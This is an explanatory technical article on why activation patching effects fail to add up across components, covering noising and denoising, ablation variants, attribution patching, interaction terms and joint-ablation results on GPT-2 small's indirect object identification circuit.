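# Why activation patching effects do not add up, and why attribution patching loses accuracy when many features are active

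## Ablation, activation patching and attribution patching

Mechanistic interpretability studies which internal parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour and what each part contributes. Much of its evidence comes from interventions. A researcher picks one component, such as an attention head or a single neuron, and removes or replaces its activation, the number or vector it produces on a given input. The researcher then measures how much the output changes and uses that as the component's score.

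Researchers then rank the components by score, keep the highest-scoring ones as the circuit responsible for the behaviour, and ablate everything else at once to see whether the behaviour survives. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that nearly every study in the field uses one-at-a-time measurements in this way to make decisions about whole sets of components. They also prove that these measurements need not predict what happens when the same components change together. The size of the error depends on how the network is built and how the researcher removes a component.

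### The residual stream

Current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of its input (a word or a piece of one) into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as reading from a running sum of vectors, the residual stream, and adding its output back into that sum. An attention layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, each moving information from one token's position to another's. An MLP layer is a set of neurons that processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

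Each component, such as an attention head, adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream is a sum of the components' contributions. Later layers apply nonlinear functions to this sum, after which the contributions are no longer separate.

### A task, a measure and two prompts

Researchers often test these methods on indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that has occurred only once. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads. Some detect which name has occurred twice, others use that signal to steer attention away from that name, and a group called name movers copies the remaining name to the output. Backup name movers take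 over the copying only when a researcher disables the regular ones.

The usual output measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences, Wang and colleagues found a mean difference of 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The measure ignores the rest of the vocabulary. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the same model reached only 79.7% accuracy in a run on the task, presumably because the right name also needed a higher logit than every other token.

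In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer the logit difference to other common measures because components that raise both names equally cancel out of it and because it is close to a linear function of the residual stream. Probabilities are less suitable because a component that adds 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Effects measured in probabilities would therefore fail to add up even if the effects on the logits added up exactly. However, the logit difference also rises when only the wrong answer's logit falls, so a patch that crudely damages a model that was confident of the wrong name can look like a recovery.

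Activation patching uses a clean prompt, which elicits the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, which differs from it only in some chosen detail. In *Attribution Patching*, Neel Nanda uses the sentence above as the clean prompt and replaces the second "John" with "Mary" to make the corrupted prompt, which changes the correct answer from "Mary" to "John". The logit difference, still computed as Mary minus John, should then change from positive to negative.

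### One patching run, in both directions

The denoising version of the experiment goes as follows.

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Start a second run, on the corrupted prompt. Up to the chosen component this is an ordinary corrupted run.
3. At that component, overwrite the activation with the one saved from the clean run.
4. Let the remaining layers compute as usual. They now read a residual stream in which one contribution is clean and the rest of the input to them is still corrupted.
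5. Record the logit difference and subtract the value from an unpatched corrupted run.

Noising swaps the prompts: the run is clean and the inserted activation comes from the corrupted prompt. Write a for the clean prompt, a′ for the corrupted one, M(a) for the activation of component M on the clean prompt, and Y(x, m) for the logit difference when the model runs on prompt x with M held at the value m. Then

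noising effect: NIE = Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′))

denoising effect: PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′, M(a′))

The abbreviations stand for natural indirect effect and pure indirect effect, terms from causal mediation analysis, the part of statistics that divides a cause's effect among the routes it takes. Usage varies in that field. Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out that Judea Pearl's 2001 definition used "natural indirect effect" for the second quantity.

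Denoising and noising can give different effects for the same head. Suppose the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. Patching the head's clean output into the corrupted run raises the logit difference to −1, a denoising effect of 2. Patching its corrupted output into the clean run lowers the logit difference only to 2.5, a noising effect of 0.5. Both measurements are correct and swap the same two activations, but the head's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network, which differs between the runs.

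According to Heimersheim and Nanda, denoising tests whether a component's clean activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Nanda had earlier considered sufficiency a much stronger finding than necessity. Most of the field nevertheless uses noising, and Vaidvanathan and colleagues describe it as the current default for measuring importance. Activation patching also goes by the names causal tracing, interchange intervention and, for noising, resample ablation, so readers have to check whether a given score comes from noising or denoising.

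Patching in either direction finds only what differs between the two prompts. Nanda patched the whole residual stream of GPT-2 small, one layer and one position at a time, and found that the decisive information sits at the position of the second subject through the early layers and moves to the final position around layers 7 and 8. The experiment could not show how the model recognises that a name should come next, because both prompts call for a name. A corrupted prompt with three unrelated names removes more of the information the task needs and lets patching identify more components. It also changes the activations more, which affects how well the scores add up.

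### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Ablation asks a blunter question than patching: what happens if this component contributes nothing? The difficulty lies in saying what "nothing" is.

Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy. They suggested that zero is an arbitrary value and that later layers may rely on a component's average output as a kind of constant, so deleting it disturbs more than the information under study.

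Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over a reference set of inputs. This removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant. For instance, every IOI sentence repeats a name, so an average over IOI sentences would preserve the signal that some name occurs twice, which the circuit uses. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, separately for each sentence template to keep the grammar intact. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) averages over the model's pretraining data instead, so its mean ablations remove different information from Wang and colleagues'.

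Resample ablation replaces a component's activation with its activation from another prompt. If that prompt is a corrupted one, this is the same as noising. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer resample ablation to the other two, partly because it tends to keep the model closer to states it reaches on ordinary inputs. The model has produced the inserted value before, but that value may never occur naturally in combination with the rest of the run.

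### Attribution patching

Exact patching takes one forward pass, meaning one run of the model, for each component on each prompt pair. This takes little compute for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, but far more for the neurons in large models. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations to test for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla 70B, a language model from DeepMind.

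Nanda, who had begun the work while at Anthropic, proposed to estimate all these effects from a gradient. The gradient of the logit difference with respect to an activation gives the rate at which the output would change if that activation moved slightly, with the input held fixed. Multiply the rate by the distance that the patch would move the activation, and the product is an estimate of the patching effect:

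PIE ≈ (M(a) − M(a′)) · ∇Y, with the gradient ∇Y taken in the corrupted run

NIE ≈ (M(a) − M(a′)) · ∇Y, with the gradient taken in the clean run

The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and summing the results. Nanda wrote the estimate in the denoising form, while Kramár and colleagues use the noising form. They credit two papers from 2016 and 2017 with the underlying idea of replacing a function by its first-order (straight-line) approximation.

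Attribution patching is faster because backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in training, gives the gradient for every activation in the network in one backward pass. Two forward passes and one backward pass are therefore enough to estimate the effects of all components for a prompt pair. Nanda calculated the speed-up for GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads. Patching each head separately at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four forward passes, which makes it roughly 30,000 times faster. He conceded that the comparison is somewhat unfair, since researchers can test whole heads first and split up by position only those that matter.

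Nanda proposed attribution patching as a way to generate hypotheses, to be confirmed by a more rigorous method. For that purpose, missing a component does more harm than a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues include the confirmation step in their procedure by sorting components by the size of the estimate, then running exact patching from the top of the list down. Their importance score averages the absolute value of the estimate over prompt pairs. This stops positive and negative effects from cancelling but discards the sign, so the scores are suited to ranking components and not to summing their effects.

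Attribution patching was appealing partly because its estimates are linear. The attribution of an attention layer is exactly the sum of the attributions of its heads, and the attribution of a head is the sum over token positions. Nanda noted that this holds only within a layer. The attributions of a head in layer 7 and a head in layer 8 can't simply be added, because the gradient at the earlier head already includes its effect on the output through the later one. Within a layer, the estimates add up because they are dot products, but exact patching effects may not. The estimates are also accurate only to the extent that the model responds linearly between the two activations.

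### Features, superposition and load

Heads and neurons are units of the architecture, and a model need not represent information in those units. Many neurons respond to several unrelated properties of the input. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) work instead with features, which are properties of the input that the model represents as directions in activation space. When several features are active, the activation is the sum of their directions, each scaled by how strongly the feature is present. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. A network can use these to represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. This causes interference, meaning that one active feature looks like slight activity in others because their directions overlap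 slightly. They trained a small network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to recover features from a real model. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) describes an encoder that turns the activation x into a long list of non-negative numbers, f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), where σ is a nonlinear function, and a decoder that rebuilds the activation as x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec. Training makes x̂ close to x while keeping most entries of f at zero. Each entry of f is called a latent. Researchers hope that each latent represents a feature and that its column in W_dec is that feature's direction.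 They can patch a latent, ablate it or score it by gradient, as with any other component.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes an experiment on Google's Gemma-2-2B that uses one public autoencoder from the Gemma Scope collection for each of the model's 26 layers. Together the autoencoders have 425,984 latents, compared with 234 ordinary components. For a given example, about 10,700 to 31,100 latents differ between the clean and corrupted inputs and so receive a nonzero attribution score. Gradient estimates are almost necessary at that scale.

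Load is the number of features active at the same time on one input. For an autoencoder, the nearest measurable quantity is its L0, the average number of active latents per token. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports an L0 close to 100 for the standard Gemma Scope autoencoders. L0 measures the model's own load imperfectly, because changing the strength of the sparsity penalty used in training changes the count for the same activations.

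A "dense" regime here means one with high load, which has little to do with whether individual latents are dense. Sun and colleagues call a latent dense if it fires on more than 10% of all tokens, and some latents that track a token's distance from the start of its sentence meet this threshold. Each dense latent adds at most one to the load on any token. The load can also be high without any dense latents. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents with an average load of 100, the average latent fires on only 0.6% of tokens.

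"Dense" can also describe a model's weights. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI train transformers in which as few as 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, and they call ordinary models dense. Weights stay fixed after training, but the number of active features changes from one token to the next, and a model with dense weights may well have few features active on a given input. Gao and colleagues set the sparsity of activations separately from that of weights, allowing about one in four activations to be nonzero where components read from and write to the residual stream.

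## What it means for component effects to add up

Suppose a researcher ablates two heads separately and the logit difference falls by 1 each time. Ablating both might lower it by 2, by much more, or by no more than 1. The joint effect depends on how later layers combine the two heads' outputs, which the separate ablations do not measure.

Let Y(S) be the logit difference when the model runs on the clean prompt with every component in the set S patched to its corrupted value. Y(∅) is then the clean output, with nothing patched. The joint effect of S is the drop in logit difference, Y(∅) − Y(S). When S has one component, this is that component's noising effect (NIE). Effects are additive on S if the joint effect equals the sum of its members' NIEs.

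### An exact decomposition

For two components A and B, the cross-interaction is whatever part of the joint effect the two single effects leave over:

xINT(A, B) = [Y(∅) − Y(A, B)] − NIE(A) − NIE(B)

A positive value means that ablating both does more damage than the single scores add up to. For three components, subtract the three single effects and the three pairwise cross-interactions from the joint effect. Larger groups follow the same rule, so xINT(T) is the part of T's joint effect that no smaller group within T accounts for. In terms of model runs it is an alternating sum over all subsets R of T, where |T| is the number of members in T:

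xINT(T) = −Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) Y(R)

Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that these pieces always add up to the joint effect:

Y(∅) − Y(S) = Σ NIE(M) + Σ xINT(T)

The first sum runs over the components M in S, and the second over every subset T of S with at least two members. To prove the equation, we substitute the definition of xINT, which turns the right-hand side into a sum of outputs. Each output with some but not all of S patched appears equally often with a plus sign and a minus sign, so these outputs cancel, leaving only the clean output and the output with all of S patched.

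The decomposition therefore holds exactly for any function of a set, whether or not a transformer computes it. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same decomposition for the model's full list of logits using Möbius inversion, a standard tool of combinatorics. The sizes of the terms have to be measured by experiment.

Ten components have 10 single effects and 1,013 possible interactions: 45 pairs, 120 triples and 848 larger groups. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small have 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 2.2 × 10^43 interactions in total. Computing every interaction would take one run for each subset of components.

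Measuring the total of all the interactions takes less compute by comparison. For GPT-2 small, it takes one clean run, 144 runs each with a different head ablated, and one run with every head ablated. The joint effect minus the sum of the single effects is the error from adding up the scores, but it does not show which groups of heads cause that error.

Testing every pair may not find the responsible group either. Suppose three components each write 2 and the output is their sum, capped at 2. Ablating any one or two of them leaves the output at 2, but ablating all three reduces it to 0. Every individual effect and pairwise interaction is therefore zero, and the whole joint effect is a third-order interaction.

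Gong and colleagues prove a result between these extremes. For a component u and a set S that does not contain it, ablating S changes the effect of ablating u by exactly the sum of all interactions, of every order, that join u to members of S. Computing this change takes four runs, however large S is.

### Equal single scores, different joint effects

Suppose components A and B each output 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The readout is the function that turns their outputs into the model's output.

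If the readout is min(3, A + B) and A and B are both 2, the clean output is 3 because their sum exceeds the cap. Ablating either component alone lowers the output to 2, a drop of 1. Ablating both lowers it to 0, a drop of 3. The single scores add up to 2, so xINT is +1. The two components are partly redundant, since each makes up for some of the loss when the other is ablated.

If the readout is max(0, A + B − 3), the clean output is 1. Ablating A reduces the sum to 2, which is below the threshold of 3, so the output drops by 1 to 0. Ablating B also lowers the output by 1. Ablating both still lowers it by only 1, because the output can't go below 0. The single scores again add up to 2, but now xINT is −1. Neither component produces any output without the other, so each single score includes all the output they produce together.

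The single scores are 1 and 1 in both cases, but the joint effects are 3 and 1, so no method of combining the single scores could give both joint effects. A researcher who ranks components by NIE would place each component of the redundant pair below an independent component with an effect of 1.5, although removing the pair has twice that effect.

With the readout |A − B|, which works like an exclusive-or, ablating one component even changes the sign of the other's effect. The clean output is 0. Ablating either A or B alone raises it to 2, so each has a noising effect of −2 and looks harmful. Ablating both returns the output to 0, so the joint effect is 0 and xINT is +4. Once A is ablated, ablating B lowers the output by 2, so B now supports the output. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small whose effects change sign in this way.

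Measuring more about each component in the intact model doesn't necessarily help. Gong and colleagues prove that a dormant backup can match an irrelevant component in its activation, in the gradient of the output with respect to it, and in its single-ablation effect. For example, suppose A and B each write 2 and the output is A + B, capped at 2. With A intact, removing B or changing it slightly doesn't affect the output. The same is true of a component that also writes 2 but has no connection to the output. After A is ablated, removing B lowers the output from 2 to 0, while removing the unconnected component still has no effect.

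### One component and its bypass

The same arithmetic applies to a single component if everything that carries information past it counts as the second one. A transformer always has such a bypass, as the sums within one layer show. With x for the residual stream and h₁ to hₙ for the attention heads, they are:

z = x + h₁(x) + … + hₙ(x)

next x = z + MLP(z)

The plain x and z in these sums are skip connections, which carry the stream forward unchanged. When a researcher patches the head h₁, later layers still receive x and the outputs of the other heads, all computed on the original prompt. When a researcher patches the MLP, later layers still receive the unpatched z. In both cases, the later layers apply nonlinear functions to the sum of the patched output and these unpatched terms.

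Statisticians have a name for the variable that causes the trouble, here the earlier residual stream. They call it a recanting witness, because it affects the outcome both through the component of interest and around it. In a medical study, nobody can observe the same patient with one half of the body treated and the other half untreated. In a neural network, the corresponding experiment takes only four forward passes, the same ones that give NIE and PIE. Subtracting PIE from NIE leaves the interaction with the bypass:

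INT = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′, M(a)) + Y(a′)

Here Y(a) and Y(a′) are the outputs of the unpatched clean and corrupted runs, and the two middle terms are the outputs after noising and after denoising. Therefore, NIE = PIE + INT. The head in the previous section's example, with a denoising effect of 2 and a noising effect of 0.5, has an INT of −1.5.

In the examples with A and B, suppose B is A's entire bypass. With the capped sum, A's clean value raises the corrupted output from 0 to 2, so PIE is 2. NIE is 1, so INT is −1. With the threshold, A's clean value alone does not change the corrupted output, so PIE is 0 and INT is +1. The table also includes the other two cases.

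| Readout | NIE of A | PIE of A | INT of A | Joint effect of A and B | xINT(A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| min(3, A + B) | 1 | 2 | −1 | 3 | +1 |
| max(0, A + B − 3) | 1 | 0 | +1 | 1 | −1 |
| \|A − B\| | −2 | 2 | −4 | 0 | +4 |

INT and xINT both compare A's effect with B present to A's effect with B absent, but they subtract in opposite orders, so their signs are opposite in every row with an interaction. INT is A's effect with a clean bypass minus its effect with a corrupted bypass. xINT is A's effect after B is ablated minus its effect before. In the redundant case, INT is 1 − 2 = −1 and xINT is 2 − 1 = 1.

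INT and the cross-interaction between A and B are exact opposites only because A and B together make up everything that differs between the prompts, and neither takes input from the other. In a real model, A's bypass contains many components. INT reflects A's combined interaction with all of them, so its sign does not determine the sign of A's cross-interaction with any particular one.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues also split the total difference between the clean and corrupted outputs into PIE, INT and the effect of the bypass alone, with the component held at its corrupted value. In the threshold example these are 0, 1 and 0, so the entire effect is interaction, and there is no fact about how much of it belongs to A and how much to B. PIE is zero here even though the output disappears without the component, so PIE is not the component's true importance with the contamination removed, despite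 what the name "pure indirect effect" might suggest.

### When the interaction vanishes

Vaidvanathan and colleagues derive a formula for the size of INT. Let δ_M be the component's clean activation minus its corrupted activation, and let δ_B be the same difference for the bypass. Let Ψ be the function the rest of the network applies to the residual stream to produce the output. Adding δ_M, δ_B or both to the corrupted stream gives the streams of the other three runs, so the four streams are the corners of a parallelogram.

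The denoising effect is the rise in Ψ along one side of the parallelogram, in the direction δ_M. The noising effect is the rise along the opposite side, after the bypass has moved by δ_B. The two rises differ only if the slope of Ψ in the direction δ_M changes as the bypass moves. Second derivatives measure such changes in slope, and adding them up over the parallelogram gives

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

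where H̄ is the Hessian of Ψ, its matrix of second derivatives, averaged over the parallelogram. It follows that

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · (largest curvature of Ψ on the parallelogram)

The readout A × B is a simple check. Its clean output is 4 and its other three outputs are 0, so INT is 4. Its mixed second derivative is 1 everywhere, and 2 × 1 × 2 is also 4. Attention involves products of this kind because a head multiplies attention weights by vectors it reads from the stream, and both depend on the prompt.

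If Ψ is affine (linear plus a constant) on the parallelogram, its second derivatives there are zero, and so is INT. Ψ need not be affine elsewhere. If A and B had each written 1, for example, their sum would have stayed below the cap of 3 in all four runs, and the capped readout would have equaled A + B. The same network can therefore have additive effects for one pair of prompts but not for another.

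Effects also add up under a weaker condition, additive separability, which means that each component's contribution does not depend on the others. For example, the readout A² + B² is curved, but INT is zero because A's contribution does not depend on B. Vaidvanathan and colleagues use this condition to explain their results on Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. Tracr stores each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. In 99 of 129 compiled programs from a common benchmark collection, INT was below 0.00001 for every component and input pair. Testing a circuit-finding method on such models therefore hardly tests how it handles the interactions that trained models may contain.

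The bound contains a product of two changes, so interactions should shrink faster than effects when the prompts are more similar. Halving both changes reduces the bound to a quarter, but reduces the effects only to about half wherever the network is close to linear. A researcher can therefore improve additivity by choosing a corrupted prompt that differs less from the clean one, but patching then detects fewer of the components involved.

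Nobody has a usable number for the largest curvature of a whole language model. Khemais (2026) takes a step towards one in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, which gives a formula that bounds how strongly an attention head's output responds to a change at one token it reads. The bound held at all 12 places where Khemais checked it in the pretrained language model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. But combining such bounds across all the layers between two components is untested and would probably give a very loose bound. For now, the curvature formula is more useful for explaining why interactions grow than for predicting their size, which a researcher can measure with four runs.

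### Components that read from one another

In an affine network, INT is zero for every component, but the component effects may still not add up. Suppose that in a linear network A writes 2, and B, one layer later, reads A's output and writes the same number. The output is A + B = 4. Ablating A lowers the output by 4, because B then writes 0 as well. Ablating B lowers it by 2. Ablating both lowers it by 4, but the two separate effects add up to 6, so xINT is −2.

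The scores do not add up because each component's score includes the effect of the route from A through B. For the same reason, Nanda's warning against adding layer 7 attributions to layer 8 attributions also applies to exact patching. Heads in the same layer do not take input from one another, so their effects do add up if the later network is affine.

Path patching avoids the double count. In this variant, which Heimersheim and Nanda recommend for testing how components connect, a patch affects only one chosen target instead of everything downstream. If the target is the output and B keeps its clean value, ablating A lowers the output by 2. B's direct effect is also 2, so the two direct effects add up to 4.

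Khemais, in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026), works out the error that arises when an additive account of this kind holds later components fixed but the real network recomputes them. The formula covers a head and the MLP in the same layer. Let g(r) be the MLP's output for a residual stream r, including the normalisation step before the MLP, and let η be what the head's ablation removes from the stream. The MLP's output then changes by

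g(r − η) − g(r) = −Dg(r) η − R, with ‖R‖ ≤ Λ‖η‖²

Here Dg(r) is the first derivative of g, and Λ is an upper bound on the curvature of g. The first term is again the chain from A to B, which is present even if the MLP is linear. Only the remainder R comes from curvature. Ablating the MLP alone causes no such error within the layer, because the head has already run.

Khemais tested additive predictions on small transformers trained on a synthetic recall task, using 39 sets of ablated components. The larger the gap between the predicted and actual output scores, the less often the additive account predicted the network's answer correctly. The rank correlation was −0.83, which is unsurprising because both quantities measure the failure of the same prediction. The first 14 sets had suggested a clear threshold between good and bad predictions, but Khemais withdrew that claim when the threshold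 did not hold across all 39.

### AND, OR and adder gates

In 2024, Heimersheim and Nanda used logic gates to describe the disagreement between noising and denoising. Suppose components A and B feed component C. In an AND gate, C works only if both inputs are clean. Noising either input breaks C, so noising detects both. Denoising only one input does nothing, because the other is still corrupted. In an OR gate, one clean input is enough, so denoising detects both inputs and noising detects neither.

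They illustrate the AND gate with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that receives both words raises the logit of "Prize". With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising identifies the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words, while denoising identifies only the neuron. Restoring the neuron's clean activation is enough to restore the answer, because that activation already contains the result of everything before it.

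The readouts above are graded versions of these gates. The threshold max(0, A + B − 3) behaves as an AND gate, with an NIE of 1 and a PIE of 0. The cap min(3, A + B) is a partial OR gate. With a cap of 2, it would be a complete OR gate, with an NIE of 0, a PIE of 2 and an INT of −2.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third type, the ADDER gate, whose inputs contribute independently. Noising and denoising each detect all its inputs. To sort a circuit's connections by type, they search for the circuit once by noising and once by denoising. They label connections found only by noising as AND, those found only by denoising as OR, and those found by both as ADDER.

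An OR gate also makes the result of some searches depend on their order. Suppose an algorithm corrupts connections one at a time and discards each one whose loss makes no difference. If it corrupts A first, the output doesn't change, so it discards A. When it then corrupts B, the output collapses because A is already gone, so it keeps B. If it had started with B, it would have kept A. Chen and colleagues note that the resulting circuit can still reproduce the model's behaviour well, since the gate works with only one input. But the circuit is incomplete, and removing it from the model may leave the behaviour intact.

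An exclusive-or does not fit any of the three gates, although Chen and colleagues claim that any circuit is a combination of them. Patching either input changes the output strongly under both noising and denoising, so their rule would classify the exclusive-or as an adder. But in the example with |A − B|, the single effects of −2 and −2 add up to −4, while the joint effect is 0.

Heimersheim and Nanda also give a later head that depends on an earlier one as an example of an AND structure, which is misleading for the linear chain from A to B. The chain's xINT is negative, as it is for an AND gate, but denoising A alone restores the whole output. A negative xINT therefore can't show whether two components are both required or merely lie on the same route, but comparing NIE with PIE can.

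The sorting rule also depends on the cut-off used in each search. Chen and colleagues found that if the noising search keeps many more connections than the denoising search, the rule labels some adders as AND, so they keep the same number of connections in both circuits. Measuring INT doesn't require a cut-off, but it doesn't identify the kind of relation that produces the value. Vaidvanathan and colleagues report that in GPT-2 small, heads with INT of the same sign can have cross-interactions of opposite sign with the same partner.

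### Patching and ablation can disagree without any interaction

Researchers often compare patching and ablation results for the same component. Khemais proves that a disagreement between them is not necessarily a sign of interaction, using a model that is additive by construction. Each component i adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, scaled by a coefficient αᵢ(x) that depends on the input. A linear function turns the stream into a score, and the sign of the score decides between two answers. Let βᵢ be component i's contribution to the score per unit of αᵢ.

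Suppose two prompts, a donor and a receiver, lead to different signs. Patching component i from the donor into the receiver changes the receiver's score by βᵢ[αᵢ(donor) − αᵢ(receiver)]. Ablating the component in the receiver changes the score by −βᵢαᵢ(receiver). Patching therefore measures how the component's contribution differs between the two prompts, while ablation measures its contribution on the receiver alone, so the size of one effect doesn't limit the size of the other.

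Khemais constructs a case in which patching any one component flips the decision, but ablating any one component does not. The construction works for two or more components. In the two-component version, each component has a coefficient of 1 on the donor and −0.5 on the receiver, and the score is the sum of the coefficients, so the donor scores 2 and the receiver scores −1.

- Patching one component into the receiver gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The sign flips.
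- Ablating one component in the receiver gives 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. The sign stays the same.

The remaining component did nothing different, though a researcher who saw only these outcomes might conclude that it had compensated for the damage. Patching both components raises the score by 3, twice the effect of patching one, and ablating both raises it by 1, twice the effect of ablating one. NIE equals PIE for each component.

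The patch and the ablation disagree for two reasons. They differ in size, since the patch replaces −0.5 with 1 and the ablation replaces it with 0. Reporting only the decision also hides that the scores add up, because a sum can change without crossing zero. A researcher looking for interactions should therefore compare changes in the score and use the same two activation values in both directions, as NIE and PIE do.

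Khemais states the theorem for ablation that edits the model's weights. But for a single component, removing a direction from its output weights has exactly the same effect as removing it from the activation and letting later layers recompute, so the theorem is also relevant to ordinary activation ablation.

The disagreement also occurs in trained networks. In one of the small recall transformers, a search by patching found a single site, the output of the first MLP, that was sufficient to change the answer. Patching it flipped the answer on 85% of 20 validation pairs, but after the weights at the same site were ablated, the model was still correct on 57% of the receiver-type inputs. Khemais looked for the same pattern in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's circuits for indirect object identification and found it in most of the five cases tested, though it was weak or absent in at least one. Unlike the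 idealised model, these networks are not additive, so part of the disagreement may come from real interactions.

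## Joint ablations in real models

Ablating all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small harms indirect object identification (IOI) less than ablating 26 of them. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects on 1,000 prompt pairs, each made up of a clean prompt and a corrupted one with the same template but three unrelated names. They ablated a head by replacing its activation at every position with its activation from the corrupted prompt. Ablating the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75 on average, while ablating every head lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating the 26 heads also lowered it more on 860 of the 1,000 individual pairs.

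Ablating the 118 heads outside the circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already ablated. Counting drops as positive, the second effect minus the first is −2.52, which is the cross-interaction between the circuit and the other heads. Adding this to the separate drops of 4.75 for the circuit and 1.44 for the other heads gives the 3.68 drop from ablating all heads together, allowing for rounding.

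If the clean logit difference was close to the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues found, ablating every head leaves the two names with almost equal logits, which makes sense when no head carries information about which name occurred twice. Ablating only the circuit leaves the wrong name's logit higher by more than 1. The usual faithfulness test, which ablates everything outside the circuit, would measure the 1.44 but would not show that the same heads lower the logit difference once the circuit is ablated.

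### Noising and denoising scores of single heads

Heads with the same role in the circuit tend to have similar patterns of scores. The table lists five heads, with their rank among all 144 in brackets. Rank 1 is the most helpful. L9H9 means head 9 of layer 9.

| Head | Role | PIE | INT | NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | name mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
| L9H6 | name mover | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
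| L5H5 | induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2) |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1) |
| L10H7 | negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | 0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

Name mover heads copy the right name to the output. Inserting L9H9's clean activation into a corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than for any other head, but replacing it in a clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294. Ablating L9H6, the second most effective name mover, in the clean run even raises the logit difference, so a researcher who ranks heads by noising alone would mistake it for one of the most harmful heads in the model.

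The induction head L5H5 shows the opposite pattern. It is one of nine heads that help detect the repeated name. S-inhibition heads such as L8H6 use that signal to steer the name movers away from that name. A corrupted prompt with three unrelated names contains no repetition to detect, so restoring L5H5 alone has almost no effect. In the clean run, the rest of the circuit depends on the signal, and ablating L5H5 lowers the metric by more than 1. The two negative name movers write the wrong name to the output and look harmful by either measure.

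Switching from noising to denoising therefore replaces one set of errors with another. With a cutoff at the top 26 heads, noising keeps all nine detectors but loses L9H6. It also moves four backup heads that behave much like name movers from ranks 4–12 down to ranks 15–128. Denoising keeps the name movers but loses eight of the nine detectors. The means also hide a lot of variation. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of PIE across prompt pairs is larger than the mean.

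Vaidyanathan and colleagues also ablated heads in pairs. The four S-inhibition heads and the nine detectors form 36 pairs, all with negative cross-interactions, as expected in a chain where later heads rely on earlier ones. The strongest, −0.503, is between L8H6 and L5H5. The S-inhibition heads and the two negative name movers, L10H7 and L11H10, form 8 pairs, all with positive cross-interactions. The harm from the negative name movers depends on S-inhibition. Ablating L8H6 shrinks the noising effect of L10H7 from −1.25 to −0.62 and that of L11H10 from −0.83 to −0.41.

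Much of this cancels in the total, since the 36 negative values add up to −3.49 and the 8 positive ones to +2.62. The 26 single noising effects add up to 5.66, which overstates the circuit's joint effect of 4.75 by only about a fifth. The sum of single scores can therefore be fairly close to the joint effect of a whole circuit even when such sums are far from the joint effects of groups of heads within it.

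### Agreement between the two rankings

To see how common such disagreements are, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all heads twice for several tasks and models, once by mean noising effect and once by mean denoising effect. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the corrupted prompt switches one word between singular and plural. It was 0.603 for a gender bias task and 0.513 for Greater-Than, which involves completing a range of years. These tasks differ in more than the distance between their clean and corrupted prompts, so the comparison within IOI, where only the corruption changed, is more informative. The correlation there was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used three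 unrelated names.

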